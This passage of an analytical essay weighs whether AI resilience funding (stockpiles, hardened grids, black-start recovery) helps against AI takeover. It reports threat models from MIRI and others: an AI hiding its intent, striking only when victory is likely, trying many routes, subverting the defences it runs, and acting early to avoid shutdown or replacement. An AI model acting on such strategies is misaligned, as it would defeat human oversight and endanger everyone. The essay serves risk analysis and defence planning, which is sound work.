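# Whether Resilience and Recovery Investments Keep Their Value if AI Failure Is Total

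## What resilience can mean when the threat is an AI takeover

Resilience is a society's ability to keep functioning, or to limit harm, during a crisis. Governments have long paid for resilience against floods, epidemics and war. In 2026, charities, AI companies and governments put large sums into resilience against disasters that powerful AI systems could cause on their own or help people cause. Some writers on AI risk think this spending is pointless against the worst of these disasters, in which a machine far more capable than any human permanently takes control of the world. They argue that no power grid or granary would withstand it and no one would be left to rebuild. Even if they are right about that case, the spending may still be worthwhile.

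### Kinds of preparation

A food stockpile is a simple example of resilience. A country that has stored three months of grain can feed its people for three months without shipping, even if it can do nothing about whatever stopped the ships.

Hardening means making a particular system, such as a power grid or a water supply, harder to break, seize or misuse. For example, a water company can harden its pumps by taking their controls off the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures aimed specifically at AI, including hardware that lets robots and other autonomous machines act only with cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure.

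Redundancy is spare capacity, such as a hospital's diesel generator, a second supplier for a vital drug, or a transformer kept in a warehouse. It costs money every year and provides no benefit until the main system fails.

Recovery means restoring food, power, government and other functions once someone has stopped the disaster. Electricity shows why this takes planning. Most large power stations need outside power to run their pumps, fans and control systems before the generators can start. After a complete blackout there is none, so grid operators keep some stations that can start unaided, often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with a small diesel engine beside them. In a process called a black start, these stations send power along a stretch of line to start the next station, and operators restore the grid piece by piece.

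An AI catastrophe would complicate that sequence. Gruetzemacher's plan for stopping an AI system that has escaped control begins with containment, which means cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity the system needs to run. In the most serious class of incident, authorities would shut down power and production themselves and accept catastrophic collateral damage. A black start that came too early would then be dangerous, because copies of the system could lie dormant on scattered devices and resume running when the power returned. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, eliminating the threat, before recovery. He also lists food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and redundant power among the priorities for investment, because people would have to survive the containment measures as well as the AI system itself.

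### Partial and total failure

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. It does not have to be superintelligent, and a weaker one could do great harm before people shut it down. A failed attempt is an AI system's bid for lasting power that people stop, however much damage it does first.

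A decisive takeover is a seizure of control by AI that humans can neither stop nor reverse. An AI system could carry one out if it had a decisive strategic advantage, the usual term for a lead in power large enough to dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Total failure is an AI catastrophe that ends in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Partial failure is an AI catastrophe of any size after which people still hold enough power to recover. Even a catastrophe that killed a billion people would be a partial failure if the survivors could still run their own affairs and rebuild.

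The official definition of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Gruetzemacher adopts, draws the line in nearly the same place. It covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly ...". The "impossible" cases correspond to total failure. Gruetzemacher notes that these are all permanent but range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, so they need not involve extinction. Total failure could also happen without a rogue AI taking over, if people depended on AI systems for so long that they lost the skills to do without them or the ability to agree on switching them off. Food stockpiles would make little difference to such a failure.

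### The conditional claim and the overall claim

Arguments against resilience often conflate two claims. The first is that resilience does nothing if failure is total. The second, much stronger claim is that resilience is therefore a poor investment overall.

If AI failure is total, resilience and recovery investments lose their value almost by definition. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would mean that people's preparations had failed to prevent it, and neither leaves any possibility of recovery. One minor objection is that people might survive without any power over their fate. Stored grain might feed some of them for a time, but it would not restore their control. Gruetzemacher accepts the main point and says that "impossible" cases call for no response or recovery plan.

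Yet he also recommends investing in resilience immediately, with exactly those cases in mind. This is consistent, because a catastrophe is labeled "total" only after the event. If hardening turned what would have been a decisive takeover into a long and costly struggle that people won, the result would be classed as a partial failure. Judging resilience only by total failures therefore leaves out every case in which it worked.

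The claim that resilience investments are worthless if AI failure is total doesn't show that they are worth little overall. For that, a critic needs further premises, most obviously about how likely total failure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a hundred possible futures, seventy have no catastrophe, twenty have a partial failure and ten have a total one. A programme that halves the damage in the twenty partial failures and does nothing in the ten total ones is worth a good deal. If there were instead one partial failure and twenty-nine total ones, the same programme would be worth very little.

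A critic also has to assume that resilience does not change those odds. If the programme turned even one of the ten total failures into a partial one, it would have saved a human future, which could easily outweigh everything it did in the other twenty cases. Gruetzemacher thinks security engineering can do this by closing off routes of attack until regaining control is "extremely costly" rather than impossible. So far this is a design proposal that nobody has demonstrated at the scale that matters. Resilience could also make total failure more likely, because AI developers who believe that society has good defences may take more risks.

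Resilience also has to be compared with other uses of the money, usually alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A stockpile that would certainly be useful is still a poor investment if the same sum spent on alignment would prevent the disaster. But the comparison has to be between the next million dollars spent on each. If alignment research lacks able people more than it lacks funds, another million may achieve little there, and resilience could be the better investment even for someone who fully accepts the conditional claim.

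Defenders of resilience have three main replies to the overall claim. Resilience may give people more time to notice what is happening and act. It may make a takeover harder or require more resources, and so make an AI system less likely to attempt one. And it may limit the damage from failed attempts and partial failures, including those that lead to something worse. The value of these benefits depends partly on the other defence layers, since resilience is needed only when prevention and response have failed to stop something.

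### The money

The largest single promise of funds comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's co-founders, as head of a programme called AI Resilience. That June Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set out its four areas:

- bio-resilience, to help prevent engineered pandemics;
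- cyber-resilience, to protect critical systems, especially those of organisations that cannot afford strong defences;
- AI model safety, which covers independent evaluation and alignment research;
- the effects of AI on young people.

The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme. It also expected to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences "in the years ahead", but Zaremba did not say how much would go to each. A large share is likely to go to the life sciences, for which the Foundation announced $100 million in grants in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

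Zaremba explained the programme by describing a change of mind. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still calls that problem critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". He draws on the history of fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until insulation, circuit breakers and independent testing made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch. He argues that AI needs the same layers of protection, but built in years instead of decades or millennia.

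The history of fire and electricity supports spending against partial failures, but it is weak evidence about total ones. When a city burned, its neighbours survived, and the survivors wrote building codes. People learned to live with both technologies through repeated mistakes. A decisive takeover would allow no second attempt, so a critic can accept everything Zaremba writes about hydrants and still argue that the comparison doesn't hold for total failure, which is the case in dispute.

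That critic's objection also applies to the programme less directly than its name suggests. Model safety is mostly prevention, which people who dismiss resilience tend to want more of. The work on young people has no bearing on takeover. Food reserves and backup power, which Gruetzemacher puts near the top of his list, are not among the programme's four areas. Zaremba justifies the remaining two areas, the biological and cyber work, chiefly by the danger of malicious people using AI. That danger would justify the work even if no AI system ever went rogue, although a rogue AI might well use the same weapons.

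One example of the biological part is a $17.2 million grant that the Foundation made in August 2026 to the detection arm of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that looks for outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its method, metagenomic sequencing, reads the genetic material in a sample without searching for particular pathogens, so it can detect an engineered virus that matches nothing known. SecureBio now takes about fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result, and it intends to cut this to three within a year. If infections doubled every three days, saving those eleven days would let health authorities learn of an outbreak when it was about a thirteenth of the size. SecureBio will also extend its swab programme to three more cities, but it says that a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money.

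Others are funding similar work. In September OpenAI (the company, not the Foundation) announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to help defenders of essential services use its cybersecurity models through subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic are adding up to £200 million, again in credits and model access rather than cash. Such totals overstate how much could go to other purposes, because credits for a cyber model can't be spent on grain or alignment researchers' salaries.

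According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave away about $41 million. Giving has since sped up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relayed a New York Times report that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments across all its programmes over eight months and had paid out several hundred million. The $25 billion for resilience and the life sciences would be roughly 15 per cent of the stake at that valuation.

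Independent alignment research receives much less money. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, and said the gift helped make it one of the largest dedicated efforts of its kind. The $130 million in resilience grants is about seventeen times that gift. This gap applies only to independent research, since AI companies spend heavily on alignment internally. A funder on the Foundation's scale could transform independent research if there were enough good researchers to pay.

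Besides alignment research, another alternative to spending on resilience is restraint in building dangerous models. In *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding*, Jeff Kaufman recalls telling his colleagues at SecureBio in 2025 about a first conversation with an OpenAI employee who wanted to prepare for models that could help attackers create pandemics. Their main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways, but replied that other firms were also advancing quickly, so a halt at OpenAI would not have solved the problem. His reply rules out restraint by a single company as a solution, but leaves open whether the same money would do more if it went towards an agreement that bound all of them.

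## The argument that nothing helps against a decisive takeover

Some of the strongest supporters of an agreement binding every AI developer think nothing less would be enough. They argue that a decisive takeover would defeat any shelter, stockpile or hardened grid, so the only defence worth much is to keep such an AI from existing. The argument about shelters dates back at least to a 2015 study that was mostly about other disasters.

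### From shelters to a ban

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Nick Beckstead (2015) examined proposals for refuges, meaning well-stocked shelters with a permanent crew trained to rebuild civilisation. He wrote that building one is a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Many disasters fail these conditions. He labelled earthquakes and hurricanes "underkill" because they leave enough people, skills and supplies that no one would need the refuge. He put runaway AI in the opposite category, "overkill", alongside alien invasion, because both involve a very powerful hostile force that would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors.

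Beckstead wrote just a few lines about AI, and his verdict covers only refuges, which matter after a catastrophe has happened. He did not consider whether better-protected laboratories or power stations might have stopped the AI earlier.

David Krueger (2026), a professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, applied the same judgement to resilience in general. When researchers compiling a report on resilience asked him which capacities people and societies should cultivate for an age of AI, he objected that they were assuming humans would continue to exist. Without a change of course, he expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years, and he thinks extinction could be more likely than not. "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct," he wrote. He proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.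 He wrote that other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, gives a fuller account of why the AI would win. MIRI's *The Problem* asks readers to picture the AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but replies that space probe designers already manage with few tests and a lot of planning. It expects the AI to win through better technology, much as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. The AI would hide or make itself indispensable until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many takeovers at once and need only one to work. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide halt to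 progress towards superintelligence. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical machinery for shutting down advanced AI projects.

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, make this argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity "has essentially already lost". They expect it to consume the Earth for resources. Another page of the supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

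Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that in many scenarios well-behaved AI systems would fail to protect the world from dangerous ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and societal resilience are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are drastic: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, entrusting the world's defence to a friendly AGI that people could no longer correct, or building defences on a massive scale after an AI catastrophe. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry them out. Still, the option of building defences afterwards assumes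 a partial failure, since someone must survive to build them.

### Four premises

These writers have different purposes, and none of them sets out the case against resilience step by step. Their reasons can be rebuilt as four premises about how an AI attacker would differ from a natural disaster:

1. An intelligent attacker chooses the weakest route.
2. It stays after the attack, so no recovery phase begins.
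3. It acts only when it expects to win.
4. It may already run the defences.

An intelligent attacker, unlike a natural hazard, can look over all the defences and go where they are weakest. An earthquake releases the strain in a particular fault, whatever the building codes of the city above, so if engineers strengthen half the city's bridges, fewer will fall. A natural virus does adapt, because the variants that evade immunity spread further, but it has no foresight and can't switch from infecting people to damaging the water supply. Against an intelligent attacker, defenders face what *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post from July 2025, calls the "many-to-one" problem: they have to secure many weak points, while the attacker needs a single success.

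A victorious AI would still be there the next year and would be growing, whereas earthquakes and pandemics subside. An earthquake's shaking lasts minutes, and Beckstead notes that rock breaks before it can store enough strain for a shock much above 9.6 on the Richter scale. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and came nowhere near being a global catastrophe. A pandemic lasts longer, but survivors develop antibodies and the virus runs short of people to infect.

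In *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, the educational site AISafety.info responds to forecasters who think remote communities would survive because the AI would have no reason to hunt them. It argues that the AI could kill them without hunting them, because power plants, factories and data centres could cover the Earth's surface until their waste heat made it uninhabitable. In *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario that Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI's drones hunt down and kill the people who remain in bunkers and submarines after a biological attack. Beckstead thought these were among the places where people were most likely to survive other catastrophes.

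Small earthquakes and outbreaks are much more common than large ones, and engineers and health authorities learn from them while the harm is bearable. An AI system that understood its own position would not provide this practice, because it would wait until it had a good chance of winning. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares hostile AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it has a real chance of victory. He still expects scattered incidents and some warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligences give no warning shots at all. If they are right, nobody can test defences in an attack that people would survive. A defence that could beat one year's AI systems might also only postpone the attempt until a more capable system could win.

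Unlike an earthquake or a virus, an AI system could be running the defences meant to protect people from it. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to give AI systems a part in high-level business decisions, and perhaps control of robots, drones and military aircraft, because the economic gains will be large. Some resilience spending also gives AI a role in defence. OpenAI's billion-dollar commitment to defenders of essential services, for example, includes subsidised access to its own cybersecurity models. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and favours building defences, accepts part of this worry. In a passage that readers discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he warns that a powerful AI could easily subvert centrally run defences and use them to attack.

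### A worked example with three routes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the attacker's choice of route. Suppose an AI system could take over by releasing an engineered virus, disabling the power grid, or seizing military drones, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. Hardening can lower that chance to 40 per cent, one route at a time.

After the programme has hardened the power grid, the attacker uses the virus or the drones, and its best chance of success is still 90 per cent. Hardening a second route doesn't lower that chance either, because the attacker can use the third. It falls to 40 per cent only when all three routes are hardened. If a hazard instead struck one of the three at random, hardening a single route would cut its average chance of success from 90 to about 73 per cent, and hardening each further route would cut it by the same amount.

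MIRI suggests that a superintelligence would try many approaches simultaneously, which would make things worse for the defenders. If the attacker tries all three routes, and each succeeds or fails independently, it fails overall only if every attempt fails. Before any hardening, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. With all three routes hardened, it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the attacker still wins about 78 per cent of the time.

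| Routes hardened | Random hazard | Attacker picks the weakest route | Attacker tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| One | 73% | 90% | 99.4% |
| Two | 57% | 90% | 96.4% |
| Three | 40% | 40% | 78.4% |

The middle two columns both end at 40 per cent, but the attacker's chance drops all at once. The example therefore shows that incomplete hardening may be useless against an intelligent attacker, not that all hardening is. This is a serious problem for any funder who pays to harden one route and hopes that somebody else will pay to harden the others.

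The problem is worse if nobody can list all the routes. MIRI writes that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack from a superintelligence and still have missed most of them. A fourth route that no one had thought of, with a 90 per cent chance of success, would leave the defenders at most a 10 per cent chance, however well they had hardened the other three. Even a complete list might not be enough if it were long. If an attacker tried ten independent routes, each hardened until it had a 40 per cent chance of success, the defenders would stop all ten about six times in a thousand.

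But the example also assumes that each route leads to victory on its own, which favours the attacker. Real plans have steps in common. However the AI system defeated people, it might then have to keep its data centres running without the people who supply electricity and replace broken parts. Suppose that this step, too, has a 90 per cent chance of success. An attacker that picks one unhardened route then has an 81 per cent chance overall (0.9 × 0.9). If defenders could cut the chance of success at the common step to 40 per cent, the attacker's overall chance would fall to 36 per cent, even if they hardened none of the three routes.

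An AI that tried several routes to takeover at once would still have to get through any step that all of them share. This gives defenders a reason to look for such steps before hardening whatever seems most exposed. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether there are any that engineers could defend against a superintelligence.

### What is true by definition

Once a takeover is decisive, the premise that no recovery phase begins is true by definition. So is Krueger's remark about extinction.

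Krueger's remark about meaninglessness applies equally to every other precaution. If governments agreed on the ban he wants, somebody broke it, and everyone died, the ban would have been as meaningless as the grain reserves. Nobody treats this as an objection to a ban, because a ban is meant to make extinction less likely. Resilience should also be judged by whether it makes extinction less likely. Krueger's remark that other mitigations won't reduce the risk to an acceptable level is a stronger argument because it addresses that question. It is also an estimate that people can dispute, and he gave no figures for it in his short reply.

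Even a takeover that nobody could reverse might leave survivors. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats taking control and killing people as separate questions. It estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an expanding AI's resources, so even slight concern for humans might be enough to save them. But a very impatient AI might not wait long enough to spare them. People could also die in the fighting, or because the AI wanted them dead.

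If the winner of a violent takeover left people alone afterwards, shelters and food stores might determine how many survived. Someone who cares only about humanity's control over its future could still dismiss such preparations, but not someone who also cares about the lives they might save.

### Which premises are claims about the world

The other three premises concern what an AI system would do and what position it would be in, and all three can also apply to human enemies. Generals look for the weakest point and choose when to attack, spies and collaborators work from inside the defences, and conquerors often stay. States still build defences against human enemies, and some of those defences hold.

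So the four premises are not enough to show that nothing helps unless the gap in ability is also so wide that the attacker's best route succeeds whatever people do. In the three-route example, that would mean no programme could ever reduce the figure from 90 to 40.

MIRI supports this assumption mainly with comparisons. No human can beat the best chess programs, and no eleventh-century army could beat a modern one. These comparisons show what happens when the gap in capability is very wide. They are much weaker evidence of how wide the gap would be when an AI system attempted a takeover, or of how much of its advantage would remain once it had to build factories and wait for experiments to finish.

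Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have made the same point. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a reviewer who agrees with about half of what they say, concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". These objections don't show that people would win, but they do mean that "nothing helps" is a forecast about a contest no one has seen and should be treated as uncertain.

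The premise about waiting is the easiest to doubt, at least for AI systems short of superintelligence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives three reasons why a system might act too early. It might expect its developers to shut it down or delete it, in which case a small chance of success would be better than none. It might pursue a goal that falls short of taking over the world. Or it might misjudge its chances. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model whose developers will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

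On MIRI's own account, even a superintelligence would have a reason to hurry. MIRI says that humans would threaten such a system mainly because they could build a second one with different goals. The longer the first system hid, the more time they would have to build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker AI systems may cause disasters, and they say that any warning shot would almost certainly come from a system much less capable than a superintelligence. But they doubt that people would learn the right lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They also point out that the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses.

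This is a fair warning about how people would respond politically after a smaller disaster, but it gives no reason to think that preparations would fail to limit the damage during one. MIRI itself recommends its off switch partly because the switch could provide "resilience to more limited AI mishaps".

The premise that an AI system may already run the defences depends on decisions that people are still making. MIRI says that governments and companies could act now to keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent on AI, though it thinks time to do so is plausibly running out. A hand-operated valve or a barn full of grain is also harder to subvert than a missile-defence network that runs on AI, although the people who guard and distribute the grain could still take orders from a compromised system. On this premise, who or what controls a defence matters most, and spending more on it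 does not automatically make it safer.

### When people hand over control willingly

All four premises describe an attack. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves, argues that an AI system may not need to attack. People will put it in charge of their economy and infrastructure "willingly and enthusiastically", because it does the work better and more cheaply. Since they will usually choose the most capable system they can afford, the first system able to threaten humanity will probably be running much of the economy by the time anyone worries about it.

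Those who hold back from relying on AI lose out to competitors who don't. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems for trading shares. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows every recommendation. Once such systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm completes far more trades and makes far more money.

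Dependence then makes it hard to turn back. A hospital that saves a hundred patients a week might bring in AI and save two hundred. Removing the AI would mean a hundred more deaths a week, so it would not feel like a return to normal. The essay draws a parallel with 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics complained that even this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

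Under Gruetzemacher's plan for containing an escaped AI system, the authorities would cut off power and production themselves. That would require a far greater sacrifice, and the public might not yet believe in the threat. The essay counts "we can just shut it down" among the options that are physically possible but that nobody should expect people to take.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, go further by not assuming a single dangerous system. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order.

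If AI systems could do all of this work, that dependence would end. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Each company or government that replaced people would be following ordinary incentives, and those that refused would fall behind. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but stop deciding anything important. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some of what people need to live.

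Most hardening would not affect this process. Firewalls, fences and cryptographic authorisation keep intruders out, but here people have given the AI system access and valid credentials. Spare transformers and black-start generators would sit unused because the grid would still be working. A food reserve could help people who could no longer afford food as prices rose, but only for a while, since the shortage would not end on its own.

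A state-run reserve might even make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains leverage over people who rely on it to make up for lost economic power. A government that no longer needed its citizens but controlled their emergency food would have a great deal of leverage over them.

Preparations keep some value if they let people manage without AI. Examples are manual controls, operators who still practise using them, and an off switch that officials have rehearsed using. These reduce the main obstacle in *Takeover Not Required*, which is how much people would lose by giving up AI, but can't remove it. A hospital that had kept up its old methods could still save a hundred patients a week without AI instead of none, but it would lose the other hundred that AI would have saved. The competition that rewards the investment firm for trusting AI would also push organisations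 to drop these preparations, because idle staff and duplicate equipment cost money every year.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and making democratic processes faster and more representative, none of which is physical hardening. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

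Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, which could make the path branch or reverse.

This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a steady slide, but a weaker reason for optimism, since Jedlička presents his historical parallels as aids to thought and opposition can fail. Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons it might fail, including police forces that use AI to predict and break up protests.

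If Jedlička is right about the conflict, though, manual controls and trained operators matter more than they would if nobody resisted. A movement that wanted to take AI out of the power grid would need people who could run the grid without it.

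## How the value depends on the odds of total failure

The overall value of resilience depends on how likely partial and total failures are. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, sets out a simple way to do this kind of calculation for any threat to human survival.

### Three layers multiplied together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place three defence layers between a first accident and extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who never recover. Extinction happens only if a threat gets past all three, so its probability, p, is a product:

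p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The paper uses "resilience" narrowly to mean humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe. Advance work to limit damage, such as hardening a power grid, can belong to the response layer. Spending that a funder would label "resilience" can therefore lower g as well as e.

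Suppose c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 10 per cent. The chance of extinction is then 1 per cent, and halving any one factor lowers it to 0.5 per cent. Cutting five percentage points from g lowers it only to 0.9 per cent, while the same cut lowers it to 0.75 per cent for c and 0.5 per cent for e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor one can halve the most times.

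They add that a factor close to 100 per cent may be much harder to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hit the Earth, almost nothing could keep the damage from becoming global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than on the response layer.

People who say that nothing helps against a superintelligence are making the same point about e. If e is fixed at 1, the formula becomes p = c × g, and spending on the last layer achieves nothing. But halving c or g would still halve p, so hardening that helped people contain a dangerous system early would keep its value.

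Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are less absolute about hostile agents. They use the term "agency risk" for the threat from an agent that deliberately tries to reach everybody, and say such an agent may get through the last layer more easily because it can anticipate people's survival plans. One of their five examples is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They still suggest measures, such as underground refuges, that might help against hostile agents. They give no figure for e in the AI case. Beckstead calls runaway AI "overkill" for refuges, which amounts to putting e near 1.

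### When one cause defeats every layer

The formula is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for every kind of disaster, but people can misuse it by estimating each factor in isolation. The right value of e is the chance of extinction from a threat that has already got past the first two layers. Threats that get that far may differ from the full set of initial threats.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 dangerous incidents, 950 involve ordinary AI systems, and each of three layers stops nine in ten of those that reach it. The other 50 involve a superintelligence that no layer can stop. Averaged over all 1,000 incidents, each layer on its own would let through 14.5 per cent. Cubing that figure to estimate how many incidents get past all three layers gives about 0.3 per cent, or three extinctions. The true number is about 51, because all 50 superintelligence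 incidents and about one of the others get through.

The first two layers stop nearly all the ordinary incidents, so only about ten of them reach the last layer, alongside the 50 superintelligence cases. The correct value of e is therefore about 86 per cent. Making the last layer twice as good against ordinary systems would lower the expected number of extinctions only from 50.95 to 50.48.

Defences that work well against ordinary systems can add very little if one capability defeats them all. An AI system that already monitored other AI systems and ran the power grid and food distribution would be a common cause of failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers of defence. They also leave out permanent disasters other than extinction, so their p does not include a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless.

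### A hundred AI catastrophes

A second example, again with invented numbers, includes both extinction and permanent loss of control. Of 100 AI catastrophes, people contain 60 before they do widespread damage, 30 are partial failures and 10 are total failures. One in ten of the partial failures later leads to a permanent loss, because a weakened society can't cope with what comes next. Those three bring the number of permanent losses to 13.

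Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small-scale example of this kind of escalation. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, happened at an airport crowded with flights diverted after a terrorist attack on another airport. The crowding forced controllers to stop using the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A global catastrophe could similarly weaken humanity's defences, so that a second catastrophe, survivable on its own, would cause human extinction.

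If a resilience programme halves the escalation rate, from 10 per cent of partial failures to 5 per cent, 1.5 of them become permanent instead of 3, and the total falls to 11.5. If the programme also turns one total failure into a partial one, perhaps by closing off the attacker's best route, nine total failures and 31 partial ones remain. Five per cent of 31 is 1.55, so the total falls to 10.55.

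Now suppose that 80 of the 100 catastrophes are total failures, 10 are partial and people contain the other 10. Without the programme, 81 become permanent. Halving the rate at which partial failures become permanent lowers this to 80.5, and also turning one total failure into a partial one lowers it further to 79.55.

| Out of 100 AI catastrophes | 10 total, 30 partial | 80 total, 10 partial |
|---|---|---|
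| Permanent losses without the programme | 13 | 81 |
| With escalation halved | 11.5 | 80.5 |
| With one total failure also made partial | 10.55 | 79.55 |
| Share of permanent losses avoided | 19% | 2% |

When most catastrophes are total, the programme's benefit falls to almost zero as a share of the problem. Most of the remaining benefit comes from the one converted case, which is worth about the same in both columns.

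The assumption that the programme would convert one case in both columns is debatable. If it instead converted one in ten total failures, whatever their number, it would convert eight of the 80, and permanent losses would fall from 81 to 72.9. That is over three times the gain in the left-hand column. A high chance of total failure therefore makes resilience nearly worthless only if total failures are also nearly impossible to convert. Pessimists tend to believe both claims for the same reason, the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, but they need to argue for each separately.

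### Present lives and the long-term future

The table gives no weight to a partial failure that kills a billion people and leads to nothing worse. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term future would count it this way. Bostrom defended a similar view in a 2013 paper that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite. He argued that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, should take priority because so many people could live in the future. Using a cautious estimate of 10 million billion future lives, he calculated that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million people.

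On Bostrom's view, food reserves matter mainly because they might help survivors keep civilisation going. How much they would help depends on the escalation rate, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an open question. If 1 per cent of partial failures led to permanent losses, instead of 10 per cent, halving the escalation rate would cut the permanent losses in the left-hand column from 10.3 to 10.15.

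The result is different if we count present lives. Suppose a partial failure kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people and a total failure kills half. If 30 of every 100 catastrophes are partial failures, a programme that only halves the deaths in partial failures saves an average of 120 million lives per catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, where only 10 are partial, it saves an average of 40 million. That is about 1 per cent of the deaths in that case, but most people would still think saving 40 million lives matters.

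If we count present lives, turning one total failure into a partial one is worth as much as halving the deaths in eight partial failures, because either one saves 3.2 billion people. For someone who counts only the long-term future, halving the deaths in any number of partial failures would not be worth as much, unless some of those failures led to a permanent loss.

### What the same money could do elsewhere

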